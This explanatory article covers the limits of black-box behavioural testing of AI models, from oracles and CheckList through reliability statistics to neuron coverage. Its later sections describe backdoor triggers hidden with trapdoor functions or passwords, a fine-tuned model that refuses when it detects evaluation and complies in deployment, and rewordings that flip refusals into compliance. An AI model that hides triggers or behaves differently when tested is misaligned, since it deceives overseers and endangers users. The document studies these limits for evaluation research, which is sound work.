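# The limits of behavioural testing of AI models: choosing tests, covering behaviour and explaining failures

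## What a behavioural test is, and its three limits

Behavioural testing means judging an AI model by its outputs. A tester chooses an input, runs the model on it and compares the output with a stated expectation, without looking at the model's weights or internal activity. Software engineers call this black-box testing and used it long before anyone applied it to language models. Examples include exam-style benchmarks, checks that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and trials of AI agents on simulated office work.

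To run a behavioural test, a tester only needs to send inputs and read outputs. Testers can therefore examine a product whose maker reveals nothing about how it was built, and run the same tests on models that have little else in common. The method has three limits. Someone must suspect a failure before they can write a test for it, a finite set of tests leaves most behaviour unexamined, and a failed test shows where a model goes wrong but not why.

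### The parts of a test

A behavioural test has an input, an expectation, an oracle and a verdict. For a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, the input could be the sentence "This was a good flight." The expectation is that the model will label it positive. The oracle decides whether the output meets the expectation, and here it is a one-line program that compares the model's label with "positive". The verdict is a pass or a fail. A test suite is a fixed collection of tests that run together.

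*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "oracle" to William Howden's work of 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden described an oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output, such as a table, a hand-calculated value, a simulation or an informal description of the design. The mechanism has to be external because the output itself doesn't show whether it is correct.

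Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle *D* as a partial function from test records to true (acceptable) or false (unacceptable). Each record *a* contains what the tester did to a system and what the tester observed in return, and "partial" means that *D* returns no answer for some records. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that gives the right answer for every record. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, meaning that everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle lets faults through. *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts everything correct, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. In general no oracle can be both sound and complete, and nobody knows *G* outside the most trivial cases.

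For ordinary software, the oracle may be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or the rule that a program should not crash. Little of this applies to language models. Hand-labelled data are the most natural substitute, but Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, observes that teams who build on a ready-made model usually have none for testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that answers are also harder to check because they are open-ended and vary from run to run. Testers therefore often use another model to judge the answers.

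*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such an oracle can err. The researchers generated 1,836 rewordings of 97 harmful requests and sent all of them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three classifier models voted on whether each response refused or complied. The vote flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a rewording. Three researchers examined all 312 and upheld 19. In 159 cases the rewording had lost the original's harmful intent, so complying with it was not evidence of a failure. In another 94 the model had not really complied, and the rest were unclear or the researchers disagreed about them. In the vocabulary of Barr and colleagues, the automatic oracle was badly incomplete. Whether it was also unsound is unknown, because the researchers checked only the cases it had flagged.

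The expectation needs as much care as the judge. Moshood and colleagues took theirs from system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model. In one card, the developer wrote that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". An output that complies with such an attempt is consistent with that statement but would violate a promise to refuse.

### CheckList as a worked example

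CheckList is a method and software package for testing language-processing models. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) to supplement the usual practice of reporting one accuracy figure on held-out data, the examples that developers set aside from training. They argued that held-out examples often share the biases of the training examples, and that a single average hides where a model fails.

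In this method, the tester fills in a matrix. Its rows are capabilities, the skills used to group tests. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, order of events, negation, coreference (who "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of test, which differ mainly in their oracles.

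A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples, much like a software engineer's unit test. The label is the oracle, so somebody has to know the right answer for every example. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the prediction, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Neither of these last two types requires the right label for the input, because the oracle is a relation between two outputs, together with a tolerance. In the sentiment tests, for instance, Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only when the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

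They took the idea from metamorphic testing, a software technique from 1998. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a program that computes sines. Few people know whether −0.5365 is the right value of sin(12), but because sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*), anyone can check whether the program returns the same value for sin(π − 12). Such a check needs no labels, but two outputs can agree and both be wrong. A classifier that labelled every text neutral would pass every invariance test. Relations in language also hold only loosely, unlike those in trigonometry. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers 561,267 test executions on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. A manual check of 937 apparent violations found real faults in only about 60%.

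Building one test shows where human judgement enters. For the cell where negation meets minimum functionality, the tester starts from a sentence, "I didn't love the food", and replaces its variable parts with slots to get "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester then lists options for each slot. NEGATION might have "didn't" and "can't say I", POS_VERB might have "love" and "like", and THING might have "food", "flight" and "service". The software forms every combination, here 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and longer lists yield hundreds. To lengthen a list, the tester can blank out a word, as in "I really ___ the flight", and use RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks, to generate candidates. These include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", so the tester has to sort the positive verbs from the negative ones.

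Next the tester labels the whole batch negative. This label serves as the oracle for every sentence, though it is debatable for some, since some readers would take "I didn't love the food" as lukewarm. Finally the model labels each sentence and the software calculates the share of wrong labels. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of this batch. In the code that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues released as *CheckList* (2020), a check can also return "does not apply", and the software leaves such cases out of the count. Such a check is a partial function, as in the formal definition.

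### What the suite found

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their sentiment tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. They ran the same tests on BERT and RoBERTa, two research models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on SST-2, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews. The table shows the percentage of cases each model failed for each of four kinds of negation.

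| Test, with an example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Neutral words after the negation: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

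Google's service failed 54.2% of cases with simple negations such as "The food is not poor." When the negation came at the end of the sentence, all three commercial services failed at least 90% of cases.

About 18% of the validation sentences in SST-2 contain some form of negation. BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%, but BERT failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end, while RoBERTa failed 7.2%. The benchmark scores concealed this difference because they average over whatever negations film reviewers happen to write. The failure rates do not show how often the models went wrong in use, because Ribeiro and colleagues printed a selection of tests with high failure rates, and a template generates sentences in proportions that no population of users would.

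Newer models have long since replaced all five, but testers still use tests of the same form. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" or an equivalent into questions from six benchmarks, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", and expected the answer to change. CheckList calls this a directional expectation test. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer on 48.0% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 60.3%. On the rest, the models repeated the answer that the negated question ruled out. These figures describe a kind of question that people seldom ask.

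GPT-5.6 Luna also served as the oracle in that study, and did this well. On a sample of another model's answers, its decisions about whether an answer was a repetition matched the majority of three human annotators 98% of the time. Deciding whether two short answers mean the same thing is presumably easier than deciding whether a long response complies with a harmful request. Older fixed suites are also still in use. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran the 3,728 cases of HateCheck, a suite for hate-speech classifiers, on four current models in September 2026.

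### The three limits

Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list of capabilities as "not exhaustive" and ask users to add their own. Gaps in the list matter because a tester has to suspect a failure before writing a test for it. The matrix lists ten capabilities to test, and RoBERTa's suggestions add words to the lists inside a template, but neither will produce a capability or a sentence pattern that nobody has thought of. A tester who fills NEGATION with "didn't", "can't say I" and fifty other phrases will never generate "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", because that sentence needs its own template, which someone has to think of. When Microsoft's sentiment team tried the method, it wrote tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as one for hashtags like "#IHateYou".

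Passing a test shows only how a model handles the inputs in that test. In the fairness tests, all three commercial services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". The tests did have some power to detect bias, since BERT labelled the sentence negative when it contained "black", "gay", "lesbian" or "atheist", and positive when it contained "Asian" or "straight". *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that such tests do not directly measure behaviour on unobserved inputs. Chang and Bergen (2024), in *Language Model Behavior*, put the vocabularies of language models at 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or more, so a ten-token input can take at least 30,000¹⁰ forms, about 6 × 10⁴⁴. Nearly all of these are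 nonsense, but the meaningful ones are still too many for any test suite to cover, and mathematical proofs set bounds on what a finite number of passes can establish. Results also do not always carry over to inputs very similar to those tested. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The study had 167 pairings of a model with a request that it had refused and that had usable rewordings, and in 11 of them the model complied with at least one rewording. Where the researchers found no such case against a claim in a system card, they recorded "no counterexample observed" and did not treat the claim as verified.

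The remaining limit is that a behavioural test does not identify the cause of a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues write that CheckList cannot be used directly for problems that are not behavioural, such as labelling errors, annotators' biases and lack of interpretability. A labelling error in the training data may well produce wrong outputs that a test catches, but the same outputs could have other causes, and the test records only the outputs. In their results, BERT failed 94.6% of tests on plainly neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and Google's service failed 7.6%. They could explain BERT's failures because they had fine-tuned it themselves and knew that its training data contained only positive and negative labels. They had no explanation for the failures of Google's service.

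### Locating a failure and diagnosing it

Locating a failure means finding the inputs or situations where a model fails. Diagnosing it means finding its cause, which may be in the prompt, the training, the surrounding software or the model's internal processing.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to read hospital letters and list the medicines each patient takes. The letters put current and discontinued medicines under separate headings. In the clinic's tests, the model makes no mistakes on letters without discontinued medicines, but whenever a letter includes some, it lists those too. The clinic now knows enough to warn its staff, but not what causes the failure. The prompt might say "list every medicine in the letter". The clinic might have fine-tuned the model on lists that clerks copied out without regard to the headings. Or the program that converts the letters to plain text might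 drop the headings before the model receives them. The test results would be the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair. If the converter is at fault, the clinic could pay to retrain the model on corrected lists and see no improvement.

Further tests can narrow down the possible causes. A tester could bypass the converter by pasting a whole letter into the model, headings included, or could run the same letters with a different prompt. Each test requires access to the part the tester wants to vary and a prior suspicion about that part. Diagnosing a failure by testing therefore involves the same difficulty as choosing tests.

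Even when the prompt, data and software are sound, a test result can have more than one explanation in the model's own processing. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked whether each model preferred a correct completion to an incorrect one. The models were right on 45.2% to 57.6% of the negated sentences, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the negation moved their preferences towards the correct completion in more than 95% of cases, but the incorrect completion still came out ahead in roughly half of all cases. Accuracy alone would not distinguish these models from ones that ignore the word "not". Using white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activity, Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to components in the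 later layers that promote familiar word associations. Disabling those components raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 from 50.5% to 67.8% at best.

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside open models and explained much the same failure differently. In their account, the models do suppress the original answer, but too weakly to overcome an answer they hold with high confidence. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so each account may be right for its own cases.

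## What passing a finite number of tests can prove

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but it had to get them all right because nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform. A tester could check only a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases.

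Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the program as a black box. Someone who knows how a program is built can sometimes argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he hoped that programmers would write programs so clearly structured that reasoning could replace most tests, and eventually all of them.

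### What a conclusive test set would need

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, asked what would make a finite set of tests conclusive. They used the term "criterion" for a rule that determines when a set of tests is adequate, such as "every statement in the program runs at least once". Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explain Goodenough and Gerhart's two requirements for a criterion. It is reliable if a program that passes one adequate test set passes them all. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some adequate test set reveals it.

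If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one adequate test set is correct. To see why, suppose the program had an error. Because the criterion is valid, the program would fail some adequate test set. Because the criterion is also reliable, the program would then fail every adequate set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

Testing can therefore show that a program has no bugs, if someone can prove that the criterion for choosing tests is reliable and valid. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough. In 1976 William Howden showed that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for programs in general.

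No procedure can supply a finite, conclusive test set for every program. For any program M, we can write a second program that receives a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. If the specification says the output must always be 0, the second program is correct exactly when M never stops. If such a procedure existed, a tester could run the tests it supplied for the second program and learn whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

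Zhu and colleagues also report Weyuker and Ostrand's 1980 objection that, for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If no adequate test set can reveal a program's errors, the program passes all of them, and the criterion counts as reliable because the results agree. Agreement between test runs is therefore poor evidence that the tests can reveal errors. A model might get the same score on five different samples from one benchmark and still fail on a kind of input that the benchmark lacks.

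### Open-ended inputs and sampled outputs

Dijkstra's circuit was easier to test than a language model. Its inputs formed a finite list, arithmetic gave the right answer for each, and a product that was correct one day would be correct the next unless the hardware broke. Current graphics processors can do a trillion multiplications a second, so they could work through all 2⁵⁴ in about five hours. At a trillion inputs a second, running every possible ten-token input through a language model would take about 10²⁵ years, and real inputs often contain thousands of tokens of conversation and documents.

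Howden's result does not strictly apply to a language model with a maximum input length, because the number of possible inputs is finite. The set of all inputs is a conclusive test set, but it is far too large to run.

A pass also proves less for a language model than it did for the circuit. Language models usually choose each token at random, using probabilities they have computed, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 runs on average. A single test will pass 99.9% of the time, and a tester would have to run the prompt almost 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Developers can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token, but they are then testing a configuration that users may never use.

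Dijkstra's remedy is also hard to apply to language models. Nobody designed a model's weights for people to follow, so testers generally cannot argue from how the model is built that success on some inputs guarantees success on the rest.

### The rule of three

A tester who cannot show that failures are absent may still be able to show that they are rare. Suppose a model fails on a proportion *p* of uses, and the tester draws *n* inputs independently from the same mix of inputs that users send. The model passes each test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The tester can then ask how high *p* would have to be for a run without failures to be a one-in-twenty event:

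(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher than that, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At a rate of 0.03%, a service with 100 million uses a day would have 30,000 failures a day.

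The bound depends heavily on where the test inputs came from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. If just 1% of real use is of a kind the tests never include, the model could fail on all of it, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%, or about a million failures a day.

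The bound also depends on how many failures the oracle detects. If it detects only half of them, 10,000 apparent passes support an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. The tests must also be drawn independently. Ten rewordings of each of 1,000 requests do not count as 10,000 independent tests, because a model that handles one wording well will probably handle most of the others.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep running without failure. They calculated that, for an observer with no other knowledge, a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failure. It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another *t*₀. If we count uses instead of hours, a program that has passed 10,000 tests has a 50% chance of completing the next 10,000 uses without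 failure. A service with 100 million uses a day reaches 10,000 in about nine seconds.

An observer who already had strong confidence in the program would reach a more optimistic conclusion, but most of the optimism would come from that prior confidence. In one of their examples, someone who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe that figure before testing begins.

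### Very low failure rates

Systems that must almost never fail need even more testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA consider software such as flight controls, which is typically required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would be weak statistical evidence, so a proper test would take even longer.

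Faults this rare occur in real software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish very low failure rates when a system handles few inputs in normal service but engineers can test it much faster. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, their estimate of the testing time for the same requirement falls to 16 days. Language models share part of this advantage, since developers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for users. But popular models also receive a huge number of inputs. To support a claim of less than one failure a day at 100 million uses a day, a tester would need about 300 million tests without a failure, or three times a day's real use. An oracle would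 have to judge every result, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Retraining a model to remove a failure may introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only another long run without failures can establish that a repair did no harm, so much of the earlier evidence loses its value.

### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

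The rule of three assumes that tests resemble use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved how badly testing can go wrong when they do not. The analysis concerns a model with triggers, which are inputs that switch it from safe to unsafe behaviour. On all other inputs, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. Four quantities matter:

- ε is the proportion of test inputs that are triggers.
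- δ is the proportion of inputs in deployment that are triggers.
- *L*, the loss gap, is the difference between the average harm on triggers and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *m* is the number of tests.

The tester wants to estimate the model's deployment risk, meaning its average loss in use. Srivastava proved that if the tester draws *m* inputs at random from the test distribution, no method of estimation can guarantee an expected error smaller than

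(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)*ᵐ*

To derive this, suppose the tester has received either a safe model or one with triggers, and does not know which. The probability that all *m* tests miss the triggers is (1 − ε)*ᵐ*. When all the tests miss, both models produce the same results, so the tester must give the same estimate for both. But their true risks differ by at least δ*L*, so any single estimate is wrong by at least δ*L*/2 for one of them. If each model was equally likely, the tester has received that model at least half the time. Multiplying δ*L*/2 by one half gives δ*L*/4.

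Now suppose that one test input in 100,000 is a trigger (ε = 0.00001), but one input in ten is a trigger in use (δ = 0.1). The unsafe model is harmless except on triggers, where it always does the maximum harm (*L* = 1), so its risk is 10%. The safe model's risk is 0. After 10,000 tests, the tester's expected error in the worst case is at least 0.025 × 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.26 percentage points. With no tests, the bound is 2.5 points.

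| Tests drawn | Chance of at least one trigger | Lower bound on the error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.26 |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 0.92 |
| 300,000 | 95.0% | 0.12 |

The unavoidable error is about twice the formula's bound of 2.5 points. A tester with no evidence can do no better than guess 5%, which is wrong by 5 points whichever model is being tested.

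By contrast, a tester who could draw inputs from deployment would need only 29 for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. The difficulty comes entirely from the gap between ε and δ, which can arise without deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow but used by an owner who lives where it snows on most days.

### Testers who choose their questions

That example also suggests a way out. A tester who thinks of snow can ask for snow, however rare it is in the standard data. Srivastava therefore proved a separate bound for adaptive testers, who may submit any input they like and choose each one in the light of earlier answers. For them, the expected error in the worst case is at least

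(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε)

With the numbers used above, this comes to about 0.00000225, which is 10,000 times smaller than the bound for random draws. It is smaller because an adaptive tester can concentrate on inputs where triggers are common. To prevent this, Srivastava scattered the triggers over all possible inputs with a randomly chosen hash function, a formula whose results look random. Each input then has a probability ε of being a trigger, no matter how a tester or user chooses it. The trigger rate in deployment is therefore also ε on average, so the safe and unsafe models differ in risk by only ε*L*.

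Srivastava used cryptography to make triggers hard to find yet common in use. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, a message *x* and a code π. The model internally computes such a function *f* on the code and behaves unsafely only if *f*(π) = *x*. Whoever controls the inputs in deployment holds the key and can produce a matching code for any message, so every input in use can be a trigger. A tester without the key has to guess, and with codes of *n* bits each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻*ⁿ*. No such tester with feasible computing power can then distinguish the unsafe model from the safe one noticeably better than by guessing at random.

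The result requires that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody had proved when Srivastava wrote. It also requires that the tester cannot compute *f*. Otherwise the tester could pick any code, compute the matching message, and submit the pair.

A plain password would hide a trigger from a black-box tester almost as well as the trapdoor, without relying on an unproved assumption. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a particular random string of 128 bits, a tester who makes a billion guesses has a chance of about 3 in 10³⁰ of finding it. The trapdoor also protects against discovery in use, because each message needs its own code and an observer who finds one in a log cannot reuse it with a different message. Both constructions are forms of sabotage, and both require someone who knows the secret to supply the triggers after release.

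### Models that recognise tests

Besides secret codes, triggers could include signs that the model is being tested, such as the format of the questions or the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's messages). Researchers have found models that recognise some tests. Santos-Grueiro's *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem about what testers can infer when models may respond to such signs.

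This argument assumes that testers observe a model in only a finite set of interactions, and that models can make their behaviour depend on signals correlated with testing. It also assumes that two possible models behave identically in all the observed interactions but differently elsewhere. If so, no behavioural test within that set can establish which of the two models the tester has. A perfect score rules out models that would have scored lower, but some of the remaining models may be unsafe in use.

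The proof takes only a few lines, because models that behave identically in every observed interaction produce identical data. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair exists, so Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility result. The same reasoning applies even if neither model can recognise tests. For example, tests cannot distinguish two multiplying circuits that differ only on a single untried product.

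Extra tests can be less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. A tester learns something new from each multiplication tried on Dijkstra's circuit, but may learn nothing about how a model behaves in use from a million more tests if the model responds to signs of testing and all the tests carry the same signs. Even a test that contains the exact request a user will later make may not reveal the failure.

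Santos-Grueiro illustrated this with simulated agents that had to reach a goal without falling into lava. Visible guardrails always surrounded the bridge across the lava in testing, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoided lava under all conditions. The other followed the safe path when it saw enough guardrails and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Across 100,000 runs in the test environment, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

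A further result limits how different the two kinds of behaviour can be:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between testing and use. *I* is the amount of information that everything the model observes gives about whether it is in a test, measured in units based on natural logarithms. If *I* is zero, *V* is also zero, because a model cannot treat tests differently if it observes nothing that distinguishes them from use. But the limit on *V* rises quickly as *I* increases. Complete certainty about being in a test corresponds to one bit, and just 0.007 bits allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. Since the model observes the requests, the subject matter of a suite of unusual questions reveals that it is a test, whatever the format.

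### Constructed models and trained ones

These theorems all concern the worst case. Srivastava writes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain triggers. The theorems do not establish how likely such triggers are, but they show that passing every test in a finite set cannot by itself guarantee how a model will behave in use.

Santos-Grueiro did show that a model of this type is easy to build. Using a single ordinary graphics card, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to output the label "refuse" when its system prompt indicated an evaluation and "comply" when it indicated deployment. The model chose the right label every time on new requests, but its behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the system prompts. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases,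 and it chose "comply" only once in 1,440 cases meant to indicate deployment. The experiment is evidence that deliberate fine-tuning can produce a switch, but not that ordinary training does. A tester who varied the system prompts would also have noticed something odd.

Srivastava's bounds also assume triggers that may be harder to detect than real ones. The unsafe model behaves identically to the safe one on every input that is not a trigger. Training usually affects a network's behaviour on many inputs at once, so a hidden failure in a real model might leave traces in its answers to other inputs. Srivastava also gives bounds for triggers that change the output only partly, but the formula for adaptive testers equals zero in the case where it should reproduce the main result, so these bounds do not settle how much partial evidence would help.

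The bound for random draws matters most in practice for cases like the snow example, where the test data differ from real use in a way nobody thought to check. Such cases can arise without sabotage or a model that recognises tests. A tester who suspects the difference can avoid the bound by sampling the missing inputs directly, which connects this limit to the need to suspect a failure before testing for it.

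### Assumptions that buy back a guarantee

Every guarantee from finite testing adds something to the test results, and each addition has a price.

The most familiar is knowledge of the deployment distribution. If testers can sample real use, the rule of three applies, and Srivastava's gap between ε and δ disappears. The guarantee covers only that mix of users and requests, and it lapses when either the mix or the model changes. It also cannot show that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of tests. Testers must be able to collect real inputs, which usually means waiting until after release or relying on the records of an earlier model. If the model can recognise tests, the test environment must also look like real use. Only modest claims can be supported under these conditions. *A brief update on inevitable doubt* (Strigini, 2025) similarly argues that, for safety-critical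 software, writing out the probabilistic argument can expose an outlandish claim, but a humbler version may be provable with the right evidence.

Srivastava proposes combining such samples with white-box access. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, flags inputs that seem to have triggered the unsafe behaviour. If the probe's true-positive and true-negative rates add up to 1.9, then by Srivastava's formula testers need about 1.2 million samples to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Simple sampling from deployment would need only about 18,400 samples if an oracle could judge each output. The probe is therefore useful mainly when testers can see what users send but cannot tell whether the answers did harm.

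Another approach is to restrict the inputs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input of a function proves it correct if the inputs are finite, and that Dijkstra knew this. A company could let customers choose among 1,000 fixed questions, make the model always take its most probable token, and check all 1,000 answers. This would guarantee the answers for as long as the model and its software stayed the same, but customers could no longer ask their own questions.

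Restrictions on the program can serve the same purpose. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow got around Howden's result by testing only a program's control structure, and only where a machine with a fixed number of states can represent it. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) shows more generally that if a program and its correct counterpart both belong to a known finite set, a finite number of tests can establish whether they are equivalent. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of the set. The weights of a language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each have 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, so the bound, with logarithms to base 2, is 128 billion tests. That figure holds only if one of the settings is a faultless model and somebody can work out which tests would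 distinguish it from the others.

Testers can cover a whole region of inputs with a single test if the model's behaviour is smooth, meaning that good behaviour on one input guarantees good behaviour on all sufficiently similar inputs. Civil engineers make a similar assumption when they load a bridge beyond its expected traffic and conclude that it will carry lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini reject the assumption for software, where failures come from particular combinations of events and not from too much of some measurable stress. It is also doubtful for language, since a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and in the study by Moshood and colleagues a rewording was sometimes enough to turn a refusal into compliance. Tests alone cannot establish smoothness, because it is a claim about the inputs between those tested. Even where smoothness holds, the number of tests needed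 can be huge. If inputs vary along 20 dimensions and one test covers a fifth of the range of each, complete coverage takes 5²⁰ tests, or about 95 trillion.

Developers can also combine several imperfect systems and assume that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on each answer. If each fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But confirming independence at that level would take as much testing as confirming the low failure rate directly. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. A language model and a filter that checks its answers may also fail on the same inputs, especially if their developers trained them on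 similar data.

Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every permitted input. Whoever writes the proof needs the weights or the code, so verification loses the main convenience of behavioural testing, which needs neither. It also needs a formal specification, which for a chatbot would mean defining a harmful answer precisely enough to use in a proof. Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

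## Measures of coverage, and whether they track faults

No finite set of tests can guarantee a model's behaviour, but some sets examine more of it than others. Software engineers measure this with coverage. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes (the "yes" and "no" sides of each "if") that they trigger. Suppose a banking program has a line that charges a fee when a balance falls below zero. If every test involves a deposit, the coverage report will show that this line never ran, so the programmer can see that the fee is untested even without suspecting a fault in it.

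A measure like this for AI models would help testers choose tests as well as count them. Line coverage is no use, because a neural network's code is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions that runs in full on almost any input. The numbers change from one input to the next, and they depend on the weights. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the code in each of 15 networks, which included image classifiers, steering systems for cars and malware detectors.

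Goodenough and Gerhart showed that line coverage has limits in ordinary software too. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that code coverage may not correlate with how many defects a test suite finds. Researchers who adapted coverage to neural networks therefore had to show both that they could measure it and that it tracked faults.

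### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons, the units of a network that each compute a number and pass it on. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons)

The outputs in each layer are first scaled to between 0 and 1. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a network with six neurons, where one input covers four neurons (67%) at a threshold of 0 and one neuron (17%) at 0.75. The tester chooses the threshold, so the same tests can look thorough or sparse. At 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code in the 15 networks covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons.

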